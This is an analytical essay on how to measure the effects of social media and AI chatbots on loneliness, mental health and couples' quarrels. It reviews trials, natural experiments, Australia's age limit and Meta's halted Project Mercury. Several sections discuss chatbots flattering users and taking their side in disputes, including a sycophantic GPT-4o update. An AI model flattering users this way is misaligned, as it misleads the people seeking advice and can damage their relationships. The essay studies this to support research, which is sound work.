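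In After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), Zach Rausch and Haidt objected that Ferguson had mixed trials lasting weeks with laboratory studies in which students looked at Facebook for a few minutes. They set the laboratory studies aside and grouped the remaining trials by length, using Ferguson's figures. A positive number means that cutting down on social media helped.

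| Length of trial | Number of trials | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a week | 4 | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.05 |
| One week | 7 | 0.08 | −0.21 to 0.37 |
| Two weeks or more | 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |

Rausch and Haidt attribute the pattern to withdrawal. A heavy user who stops may feel irritable and anxious for up to two weeks, as a smoker would, so a short trial measures the discomfort of quitting and ends before the benefit appears. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, found a similar pattern. Mental health worsened by 0.175 SD in trials shorter than a week and improved by 0.156 SD in longer ones. They suggested that about three weeks might be ideal. But they reanalysed the trials that Ferguson had collected, so their result does not independently confirm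 the pattern.

The withdrawal explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because feeling better after quitting and feeling worse can both be taken as evidence that social media is harmful. People could also feel worse in the first few days because they miss their friends, which would mean that social media had been giving them a real benefit. A better test would track the same people's mood every day for a month or more. If the withdrawal explanation is right, their mood should dip and then rise above where it started.

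The statistician Matthew Jané criticised both sides. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*, he disputed Rausch and Haidt's claim of a benefit from longer trials, writing that the results "absolutely do not clearly indicate" one. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, he listed errors in Ferguson's figures, which he set out to recalculate. He later took down his preliminary results because of concerns about data quality, according to the project's page, *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*.

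Comparing short trials with long ones shows only a correlation between length and benefit, because these trials randomized who quit but not for how long. The longer trials may have recruited unhappier people or asked different questions. Jeffrey Hall and colleagues did randomize the length, assigning people to quit for one, two, three or four weeks or to carry on. They found no effect on well-being or loneliness, even after four weeks, according to *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*. But the trial had only 130 people, or about 26 per group, so a simple comparison of two groups could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.8 SD or more. In another trial, limiting students to ten minutes a day for nine weeks also had no effect on their well-being.

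Newer meta-analyses find benefits of similar size from restricting social media, but they differ on whether the length of the restriction matters. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles and found a gain in well-being of 0.17 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.27), with no consistent difference by length. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, combined 35 studies and found a fall of 0.22 SD in depressive symptoms, with larger falls in longer trials.

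Neither average can include the big Facebook and Instagram trial, which had more than 31,000 people at the final survey. The 35 studies in the preprint had 7,160 in total. Adding the big trial and weighting by sample size would bring the average below 0.1 SD. The trial's control group also quit for a week and its participants were older, which are fair reasons to keep it separate. But small trials are more likely to be published if their results are striking. Among the earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a study of 140 people.

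Cutting down on social media probably helps young adults slightly on average, by between 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations. Its effect on younger teenagers is much less certain. The trials that Burnell and colleagues included all studied college students or adults, although the public argument is mostly about children.

### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Dora Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. The pay rate was $40 a week for both groups, so each person in the first could receive $80 and each person in the second $5.71.

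A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which showed messages sent from any device. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone could have gone undetected unless they admitted it. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group (SD) | Statistically significant? |
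|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working. The gap in social contact widened over the two weeks. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described improvement, about 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed experiences. In 8% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

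The researchers suggest that AI displaces small exchanges like these even when people use it for practical tasks. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect, because they assigned people to give up AI but did not assign how much they socialised. People who felt less lonely for some other reason may also have gone out more.

The effect on loneliness is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. They also changed their planned statistical model, though they report that the original model gave similar estimates.

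Attrition also differed between the groups. About 14% of the two-week group missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the one-day group had much less money at stake. Suppose giving up AI has no effect, and 86 of every 100 people in the two-week group stay, compared with 74 of every 100 in the one-day group. For attrition alone to produce a difference of 0.10 SD, loneliness would have to fall by 0.7 SD more among the 12 extra people who stayed in the two-week group than among everyone else, which is unlikely. But if their loneliness fell by only 0.2 SD more, attrition would still account for more than a quarter of the result. In the Facebook and Instagram trial, the groups' completion rates differed by only about two percentage points.

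All of the main outcomes are self-reported, and the follow-up gives a reason to be wary of self-reports. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it much less than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or time spent. The records may be too few or too variable to show a real difference. Or people who had just been paid to give up AI may have understated their use, in which case they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt.

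The trial provides very little evidence about quarrels. Zhao and colleagues did not measure conflict or question anyone's partner, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they collected. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people who rely on a chatbot most when they have problems at home. A participant who followed the rules for 13 days might also have broken them on the night of an argument.

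### Taking away only the advice

A trial that removes all AI measures the combined effect of losing every use of it. For example, a man who would normally ask ChatGPT about a blocked sink might ask his neighbour instead, and feel less lonely that week because the neighbour stays for a beer. But he might also never send his brother an apology because he can't get help wording it. The trial could therefore find that people are better off without AI even if they would be worse off without its advice about quarrels, or the reverse.

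Fang and colleagues did nearly the opposite, assigning each participant to use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day in one of nine ways, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can show whether one kind of use is worse than another, but not whether any of them is worse than not using a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell over the four weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that, without such a comparison group, holidays or the season could be the reason.

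Their trial also shows how easily an analysis can undo the benefit of random assignment. The March 2025 version reported that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, after adjusting for how long they chatted. But the assignment had changed how long they chatted, so the adjustment compared people who were no longer alike. In the later version, the difference is no longer significant.

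An experiment could block a chatbot's advice on disputes with other people for four weeks and leave its other functions working. If a participant asked whether her partner was in the wrong, the chatbot would reply that it could not advise on this during the study. Researchers need to know what she would do instead, which might be to ask her sister, ask nobody or go to bed. The block would have to cover rival chatbots too, or she would switch to one. The chatbot would still have to respond with proper help to any question that mentioned violence or threats.

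The timing of the assignment matters because most participants would not have a serious quarrel in any given month. Suppose one in ten would have asked about a dispute, and losing the advice changes their satisfaction by 0.2 SD. Averaged over everyone, the difference is 0.02 SD, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. If researchers instead got everyone's consent in advance and assigned people only when they first raised a dispute, they would need about 390 per group. This would also remove confounding by need, because everyone compared would have wanted advice.

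An experiment could remove a chatbot's flattery but keep its advice. Participants would be less likely to notice, drop out or switch to another product than if they lost the chatbot entirely, and a company could run the trial for months. The longest trial comparing sycophantic and neutral chatbots lasted three weeks. The experiment would measure how much harm flattery does, but not whether asking a frank chatbot for advice is better than asking a sister.

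### When everyone else carries on

If one girl leaves Instagram for a month, her classmates won't start meeting in the park instead, though they might if the whole class left. A trial in which individuals like her quit measures the effect of leaving alone, while Haidt's claim is mainly about what happened when a generation joined social media together.

In a 2023 working paper, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues described experiments with American college students. The students wanted roughly $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others at their university stayed on, but on average they would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The researchers call this a collective trap, because people use the product partly to avoid being the only one without it. The result shows that a person can value an app highly and still wish it did not exist, although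 what students would pay does not measure their mental health.

Unlike social media, chatbots work just as well when nobody else uses them. But if one partner comes to every argument with a list of points from ChatGPT, the other may feel obliged to do the same, even if both would prefer that neither did. A trial that took the chatbot away from only one of them might leave that person feeling outmatched, and researchers could mistake this for evidence that the advice was good for the relationship.

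Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that such problems make it wrong to rank trials of individuals above all other evidence about society. Orben is a co-author, although her own surveys had found only tiny links between technology and well-being. The paper cites an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. The message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and its influence on those users' friends produced another 280,000. Counting only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

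Removing a cause does not always undo its effect, so a deactivation trial can detect only the harm that further use would add or that a break can reverse. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would hardly forget any Spanish, so the break would not show how much the app had taught them. In an experiment on X, turning on the platform's algorithm affected people who had not been using it, while turning it off had no detectable effect on those who had. Similarly, if a chatbot persuaded a woman to leave her partner last year, blocking it this month will not bring them back together.

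Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that these problems will usually make effects look too small. That is reasonable for voting, where friends copy each other, but less clear for chatbots. People who gave up ChatGPT in Zhao's trial could turn to friends who still had it and perhaps had time to help. If everyone lost it at once, those friends might be busier. A small or null result is also still compatible with no harm at all, because even if an estimate may be too low, we don't know by how much.

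The 2026 social media preprint calculates that a short-term cut in use worldwide could plausibly relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate could be wrong because it assumes that a student who quits while her friends stay online benefits as much as she would if they all quit, and that people who would never join such a trial would benefit as much as those who do.

These problems don't make surveys more trustworthy than trials. The comparisons that misled Allcott and colleagues have the same problem with spillovers, and are also confounded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend trials for narrower questions, such as whether an individual should take a break or whether a particular design change helps. They would combine trials with observational studies, which have different weaknesses, and trust a conclusion more when both support it. They also recommend randomly assigning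 whole groups.

### Assigning schools, friends and couples together

A cluster trial randomly assigns whole groups, so everyone in a group gets the same treatment. The IRL Trial in Bradford, England, which Orben helps to lead, assigns whole school year groups so that teenage friends cut down on social media together. By contrast, *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a 23-country trial that asks people to reduce their own use for two weeks. That trial should show how effects vary between countries, but not what happens when a whole class cuts down together.

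Cluster trials need more participants, because people in the same group resemble each other and so provide partly repeated information:

people needed = people needed with individual assignment × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With year groups of 150 pupils and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 4, so 4,000 pupils assigned by year group give about as much information as 1,000 assigned individually.

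For AI conflict advice, the natural group is the couple, which is much cheaper to study. With two people per group and a correlation of 0.42, as in the Tehran study of married couples, the multiplier is only 1.42. Researchers could assign couples at random to four groups and let the chatbot discuss the couple's quarrels with both partners, one of them or neither. In the notation of the actor-partner model, where a is average satisfaction without the advice, the results for person 1 would be:

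| Who can ask about the couple's quarrels | Person 1's expected satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Neither partner | a |
| Person 1 only | a + b |
| Person 2 only | a + c |
| Both partners | a + b + c + d |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives c, the effect on person 1 of advice that only the partner can get. Because access is assigned at random, c is a causal effect of having access to the advice, whereas a survey could estimate it only as an association. The last row shows whether two partners with chatbots do better or worse than expected from the separate effects. A trial that randomized individuals and questioned only them would usually estimate only b.

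Such a trial would have to enrol both partners, which would exclude people who consult a chatbot in secret and should exclude anyone afraid of their partner. The couples who volunteered would probably be happier than average. To study other quarrels, researchers would need to enrol different groups, such as all the adults in a family or a circle of close friends.

Experiments that assign individual couples to give up chatbots also can't reveal a change in norms. If most people took their quarrels to a chatbot, friends might get out of the habit of listening, and a couple who lost access for a month would find nobody ready to listen instead. Researchers could look for this by assigning entire student residences to keep or lose access, but they would need dozens of residences, and the students would still have friends elsewhere.

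## Can bans, launches and model changes serve as natural experiments?

A launch or a ban can change a whole community at once, which no trial of individuals can do. It is a natural experiment if researchers did not control it and it changed exposure for some people but not for comparable others. Launches are also worth studying because people worry about teenagers joining social media, while most trials measure the effect of quitting (Felton, 2026, *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*).

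### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose a company adds a relationship adviser to its chatbot in one country a year before it does so in a neighbouring country. Researchers ask couples in both countries to rate their relationship out of 100 before the first launch and six months after it.

| | Before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the adviser | 72 | 68 | −4 |
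| Country without it | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A survey taken only after the launch would show couples with the adviser one point happier than their neighbours, while a study of the first country alone would show that their happiness had fallen by four points. Difference-in-differences, the method used in the Replika study, subtracts the neighbours' three-point loss from this four-point loss, giving an estimated one-point fall in happiness due to the adviser.

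The subtraction is right only if couples in the first country would also have lost three points without the adviser, which is called the parallel trends assumption. If a large employer there closed that spring and caused the extra one-point loss, the adviser had no effect. Nobody can see what would have happened without the launch, so researchers check whether scores in the two countries moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but the employer could still have closed in the year of the launch.

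Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. Suppose 2% of couples separate each year in one country and 4% in the other, and a recession raises both rates by a tenth, to 2.2% and 4.4%. The second rate has risen by 0.2 percentage points more. A chatbot launched in the second country at the same time would seem to have broken up two couples in every thousand, even if it had no effect. The method is safest when the two groups start out alike.

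### Facebook reaches the colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind on social media. Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the general public in September 2006. Users needed a college email address, so students could not join until Facebook reached their college. The researchers worked out the launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them to a national survey that had asked students about their mental health since 2000.

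After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations relative to students at colleges that did not yet have it. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers estimate that this equals 2 more students in every 100 having depression, on top of the 25 who already did. The effect was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus.

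Braghieri and colleagues also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This calculation relies on assumptions they describe as strong, including that Facebook's effect stayed constant. The estimate of 0.085 SD is far more trustworthy than the 24% figure.

The standard method for analyzing staggered launches has a flaw that statisticians understood only recently. It compares colleges that are just getting Facebook with some that already have it. If Facebook's harm grows with time, students at the comparison colleges are getting worse too, so the method understates the effect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons, and all four showed an effect that grew over the first few terms.

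In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023) doubts that the colleges were similar enough to compare. Facebook went first to Harvard and other elite universities and last to a group that included many community colleges. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect the study reports. If the researchers leave out either the first or the last group, the result is no longer statistically significant. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD.

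The authors replied that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students were more vulnerable and had Facebook for longest. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook, answered that if those students were already more vulnerable, their mental health might have changed differently anyway. Both points are reasonable, and 0.059 is not significantly different from 0.085. The study also compared students within the same college and term, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. Students who had been exposed to Facebook for more semesters had worse mental health.

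The age of the evidence is a harder limitation. Facebook in 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, and its users were college students rather than 13-year-olds, so the study provides little evidence about TikTok. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge about online behaviour goes out of date quickly because the platforms keep changing. The argument applies even more to chatbots.

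### Australia's under-16 limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026) by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the time the rule took effect and again in March and April 2026.

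| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform | almost 86% | just over 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | about 61% | about 58% |

Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, the evaluation's academic partner, calls the fall in account ownership "real, but partial" and reports that the share of children using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Most children told eSafety that the limit had made no difference to them.

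These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. Children usually open more accounts as they get older, so ownership might have risen slightly without the limit, and the true effect on accounts could be a little larger than 10 points. The season also changed, from the end of one school year to the first months of the next, which could easily affect how children feel and how often they message each other.

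The size of the fall depends on who measured it and when. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives other figures from the regulator, a drop from 49.7% to 31.3%. That is a fall of 18 percentage points, and the 37% in the headline is the relative fall. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, asked 14- and 15-year-olds whether they were complying. About 25% were complying after four months, but only about 5% two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only once two out of three of their peers did.

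A separate *BMJ* study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), did have a comparison group. It followed 408 adolescents and used a regression discontinuity design, comparing those just under 16 with those just over. Adolescents a month either side of their sixteenth birthday are much alike, but the age limit covers only the younger ones.

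The comparison is fair but includes very few people. The estimate for daily social media use is based on 49 adolescents below the cutoff and 38 above it. The gap was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is compatible with almost any effect, including complete success. The researchers designed the study to detect a gap of 45 points, which even a fairly well-enforced limit might not produce. The main analysis therefore cannot show that the limit failed, though many readers will interpret the study's conclusion of "little evidence" of an immediate reduction that way.

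The study's simpler figures tell a different story. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. Difference-in-differences gives:

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points

Half of this apparently substantial effect comes from the unexplained rise in use among the older group. If their use had stayed at 80%, the estimate would be −9. The 16-year-olds may also have been a poor guide to what younger teenagers would have done. Barnes and colleagues did not use this comparison to estimate the effect, and it is unwise to rely on it. But it shows how much the estimate can depend on the comparison group.

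### What a small first stage can reveal

Natural experiments have a first stage too, and they allow the same correction as deactivation experiments. If an event affects an outcome only by changing people's own exposure, then:

effect of exposure = change in outcome ÷ change in exposure

Suppose losing an account improves a child's well-being by 0.1 SD. If ownership falls by 10 percentage points, one child in ten benefits, and average well-being rises by 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.01 SD. A study would need about 157,000 children in each group to detect that rise reliably, according to the sample-size formula for averages.

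The official evaluation had 803 children. Surveying the same children twice improves precision, but not nearly enough. If their well-being scores in the two surveys correlate at 0.7, the smallest average change the evaluation could reliably detect is about 0.09 SD at the strict significance threshold eSafety used. If the policy reduced the share of children with accounts by 10 percentage points, losing an account would have to change well-being by about 0.9 SD to produce that average change. The finding that well-being had barely changed is therefore no evidence that social media is harmless, and eSafety says it is too early to judge the policy's longer-term aims.

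Dividing by a small first stage also magnifies bias, which a larger sample would not remove. If children feel 0.01 SD better in March than in December for reasons unrelated to the limit, dividing by 0.10 turns this into a false benefit of 0.1 SD, as large as the real benefit in the example.

Facebook's arrival had a much stronger first stage. By September 2005 about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, so if students who never joined were unaffected, the effect per user would be 0.085 ÷ 0.85, or 0.10 SD. Some of those students may have felt left out, which would make 0.10 too high. The population-level effect is simply 0.085 SD, because that figure already includes everyone at the college, whether or not they joined.

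Children who lose their accounts can also keep using the platforms, for example by watching YouTube logged out or borrowing a sister's phone. In the official evaluation, account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, but use of the restricted platforms fell by only about 5. If well-being had improved by 0.01 SD, dividing by the first figure would give 0.1 SD for each account lost, and dividing by the second would give 0.2 SD for each child who stopped. Neither estimate would be quite right, because some children kept using the platforms but used them less, and others switched to messaging.

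The limit may also have affected children who never had an account. The share who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If that made a girl without an account feel less excluded, she benefited from the limit, but the formula would wrongly count this as a benefit to the children who lost their accounts.

BMJ Group, summarising an editorial by Amrit Kaur Purba, says it is vital to separate a policy's effectiveness from how well it was carried out. That may become possible in the next few years. eSafety plans surveys through 2027, and *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-wave study of young adolescents' mental health. If enforcement improves, today's 10-year-olds could become the first group to reach 16 without accounts, which would test the effect of never joining rather than of quitting.

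There is little sign so far that the limit has also pushed teenagers towards chatbots. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety found no statistically significant change in teenagers' use of AI chatbots. In the *BMJ* study, more adolescents reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more. Australia's limit therefore can't show what happens when young people start asking chatbots for advice about their quarrels.

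### Blocks, outages and new models

Chatbots have also had launches, bans and sudden changes. For each, researchers need to know who was affected, for how long, whom to compare them with, and what else changed at the time.

| Event | Who was affected, and for how long | Possible comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy loses ChatGPT, 31 March 2023 | People in Italy, for four weeks | Other European countries | More people used tools that get round blocks |
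| ChatGPT outage, 11 December 2024 | Users worldwide, for about four hours | The same hours on other days | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also failed that day |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, 24–25 April 2025 | Most ChatGPT users, for about four days | Users of other chatbots | News of the flattery spread within days |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | Free users permanently, paying users briefly | Paying users who went back to GPT-4o | Nearly everything about the model |
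| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | The few people still choosing it, permanently | Users who had already switched | Valentine's Day was the next day |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | Users under 18, permanently | Users who had just turned 18 | Thanksgiving was two days later |
| ChatGPT starts drawing on all past chats, 10 April 2025 | Paying users outside most of Europe, permanently | Paying users in Europe | The sycophantic update came two weeks later |

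Italy's block began when its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while people in Italy started using tools to evade the block. A month-long ban can therefore change exposure for only a few days. ChatGPT was also just four months old, and probably too few Italians were asking it about their marriages for a national survey to show any effect.

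Outages are harder than bans to evade with a VPN, and their timing doesn't depend on who is quarrelling. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, so losing access for even a few hours can have measurable effects on outcomes that change within hours. For conflict advice, the useful group to study is people who tried to ask during an outage and could not. At mid-2025 volumes, a four-hour outage would block about 8 million messages on relationships and personal reflection.

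During a ChatGPT outage, the woman whose partner missed dinner might get an error message and go to bed. In the morning, he shows her that he had the wrong date in his diary. If OpenAI had a record of failed attempts, researchers could compare people like her with people who got through at the same hour a week earlier, asking both groups a few days after their attempts whether they had made up. This would avoid much of the confounding by need, since everyone compared had wanted to use the chatbot. Researchers would still need a way to tell which failed attempts concerned a quarrel. Many people would ask again when the service returned or switch to Gemini, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of waiting.

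### Four days of flattery

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks like the ideal natural experiment, because the main complaint about it was that the chatbot flattered users. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Researchers could check the first stage, whether the update changed the chatbot's behavior, by counting how often the chatbot took the user's side before, during and after it.

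Separation counts would not reveal the update's effect. In the earlier example of a country with 60 million couples, advice that a tenth of them use adds 24,000 separations a year to the usual 1.2 million. If the update had an effect of that size for four days, it would add about 260, while chance typically moves the annual count by about 1,100. Many of the added separations would come months after the update, and the divorces later still. Some of the 260 couples would also have separated later in the year anyway, so the annual total might rise by less than 260.

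The update reached nearly everyone within two days, so there is also no large group of similar ChatGPT users who kept the old version. People who used Claude that weekend may differ from ChatGPT users. Easter, on 20 April, complicates comparing ChatGPT users with themselves a week earlier, because it brought many families together and such gatherings can lead to quarrels.

Researchers could still use the update to study what people said and did that week. With access to conversations, they could check whether users who asked about a quarrel then drafted an apology or an ultimatum, and whether they later reported making up. Researchers can also use public posts. After the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found signs of grief and distress in users' Reddit posts. These posts show how the most upset users reacted, but most people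 who follow a chatbot's advice about a partner never write about it in public.

Some changes in behaviour take longer than the update lasted. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) tracked people week by week around the arrival of an AI tool and found that their behaviour changed only after a lag, which the researchers interpret as people learning and adapting. Someone flattered for four days before the old model returned would have had little time to change how she handles arguments.

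### Changes that last

The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 affected far more people for far longer. Free users lost the old model for good, while paying users could soon choose it again. But it is unclear whether the switch made the chatbot more or less flattering. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic in its own tests, whereas Cheng and Lee's team found that GPT-5 explicitly took the user's side about twice as often as GPT-4o. If couples had become happier that autumn, nobody could say whether less flattery or more of it was the cause. GPT-5 also differed in its reasoning and tone, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of flattery.

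OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Many of these users were strongly attached to it, and they had two weeks' notice. Their reactions matter, but they are weak evidence about ordinary users who occasionally ask about an argument. Valentine's Day fell that weekend, which could also have affected their answers to any survey about love and loneliness.

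Character.AI's age restriction could support the same design as the *BMJ* study, comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. The results would apply more to friends and parents than to spouses, and more to companionship than to advice. Some 17-year-olds will have claimed to be adults or moved to another chatbot, so researchers would again need to measure how much chatbot use differs between the two ages. College also confounds the comparison, because many American 18-year-olds have just left home, which changes how often they argue with their parents.

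The staggered release of memory is the most promising of these events. From 10 April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on all of a paying user's past conversations in the United States, but not yet in Britain or the European Union. If an American complained about her husband in March, those complaints might affect the advice she got in May, while a British subscriber's chatbot would have less to draw on. The difference lasted for weeks rather than days, and researchers could compare how each group changed from before the release to after it. OpenAI later said that memory sometimes made the sycophantic update worse, so the gap in advice may have been widest in late April.

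Even here, researchers need to check the comparison group. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied how Google's AI summaries affected Reddit, using forums for adult content as the comparison. Several American states had recently passed age-verification laws for such content, so the researchers had to establish that the laws did not apply to Reddit and that activity on those forums was holding steady. Researchers studying the memory feature would need to look for anything else that affected American and British couples differently that spring, and find out how many people switched the feature off.

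A study of the memory feature could test only whether advice that draws on old complaints does more damage than advice that does not. The feature may also have changed the relationship advice of few subscribers, since most would not have asked about a quarrel in those weeks. The Facebook study was possible because students had been answering the same questions in a large survey for years before anyone knew the answers would be needed. To learn as much from the next change to chatbots, researchers will have to start surveying couples before it happens, and the company will have to tell them exactly who got the new version and when. If the company also chose those users at random, the rollout would be a holdout experiment, and researchers would not need to assume parallel trends.

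## What data are needed, and who can grant access to them?

If the woman whose partner missed dinner used ChatGPT, OpenAI has a record of what she typed, the replies she got and which model produced them, but only the couple know what happened afterwards. Researchers need both the chat records and information about what happened afterwards for thousands of couples, and they depend on the company for most of the chat records.

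| What researchers need | Why they need it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and country for each reply, with any hidden instructions and memory | The advice can change overnight | Only the company |
| Share of users who raise a dispute in a given month | It turns an effect on users into an effect on a society | Only the company, for its own chatbot |
| Sycophancy score for each reply about a dispute | It measures exposure to flattery, not just to chatbots | The company for all users, outsiders for conversations they can obtain |
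| Which users the company randomly gave which version | It allows a comparison free of confounding by need | Only the company |
| What happened afterwards, from both people | Chat logs rarely show it | The couple, and sometimes a public register |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version, because GPT-4o kept the same name before, during and after the April 2025 update that made it more flattering. Hidden instructions from the company and the chatbot's memory of a user's earlier complaints can also change the answers.

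Measuring the share of people who ask about disputes means sorting millions of conversations, so a program called a classifier is needed to identify the relevant ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations concern a dispute. A classifier finds 180 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, or 98. The company would then report 278 conversations about disputes, more than a third of them wrongly flagged. Outsiders could correct for such errors if they could check a random sample of conversations by hand.

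### Project Mercury

In late 2019, scientists at Meta designed an experiment much like the published deactivation trials. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to combine surveys with the apps' logs and data from participants' phones. Nielsen, a market research firm, was their partner, and the project's code name was Mercury. Details became public in November 2025 through *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies.

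According to the brief, people in pilot tests who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, arguing that negative media coverage of the company had biased their answers. But one employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results quiet and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company.

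Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In a fuller reply, reported in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he described the study as a pilot and said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, quotes him calling such results "expectation effects".

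Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation trial. Researchers usually deal with it by measuring participants' expectations beforehand and publishing the result with a warning. The pilot's result was also unremarkable, since published trials have found similar small improvements.

The brief presents one side's selection from Meta's documents, and its account of the pilot gives no sample size or effect size. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused to dismiss one Kentucky school district's claims before trial, which means there was enough evidence for a jury to consider but doesn't establish that the plaintiffs' version is true. Still, whoever is right about the method, Meta saw the result before deciding whether the method was good enough, so outsiders cannot know whether it would have found the same flaw in a study that made Facebook look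 good.

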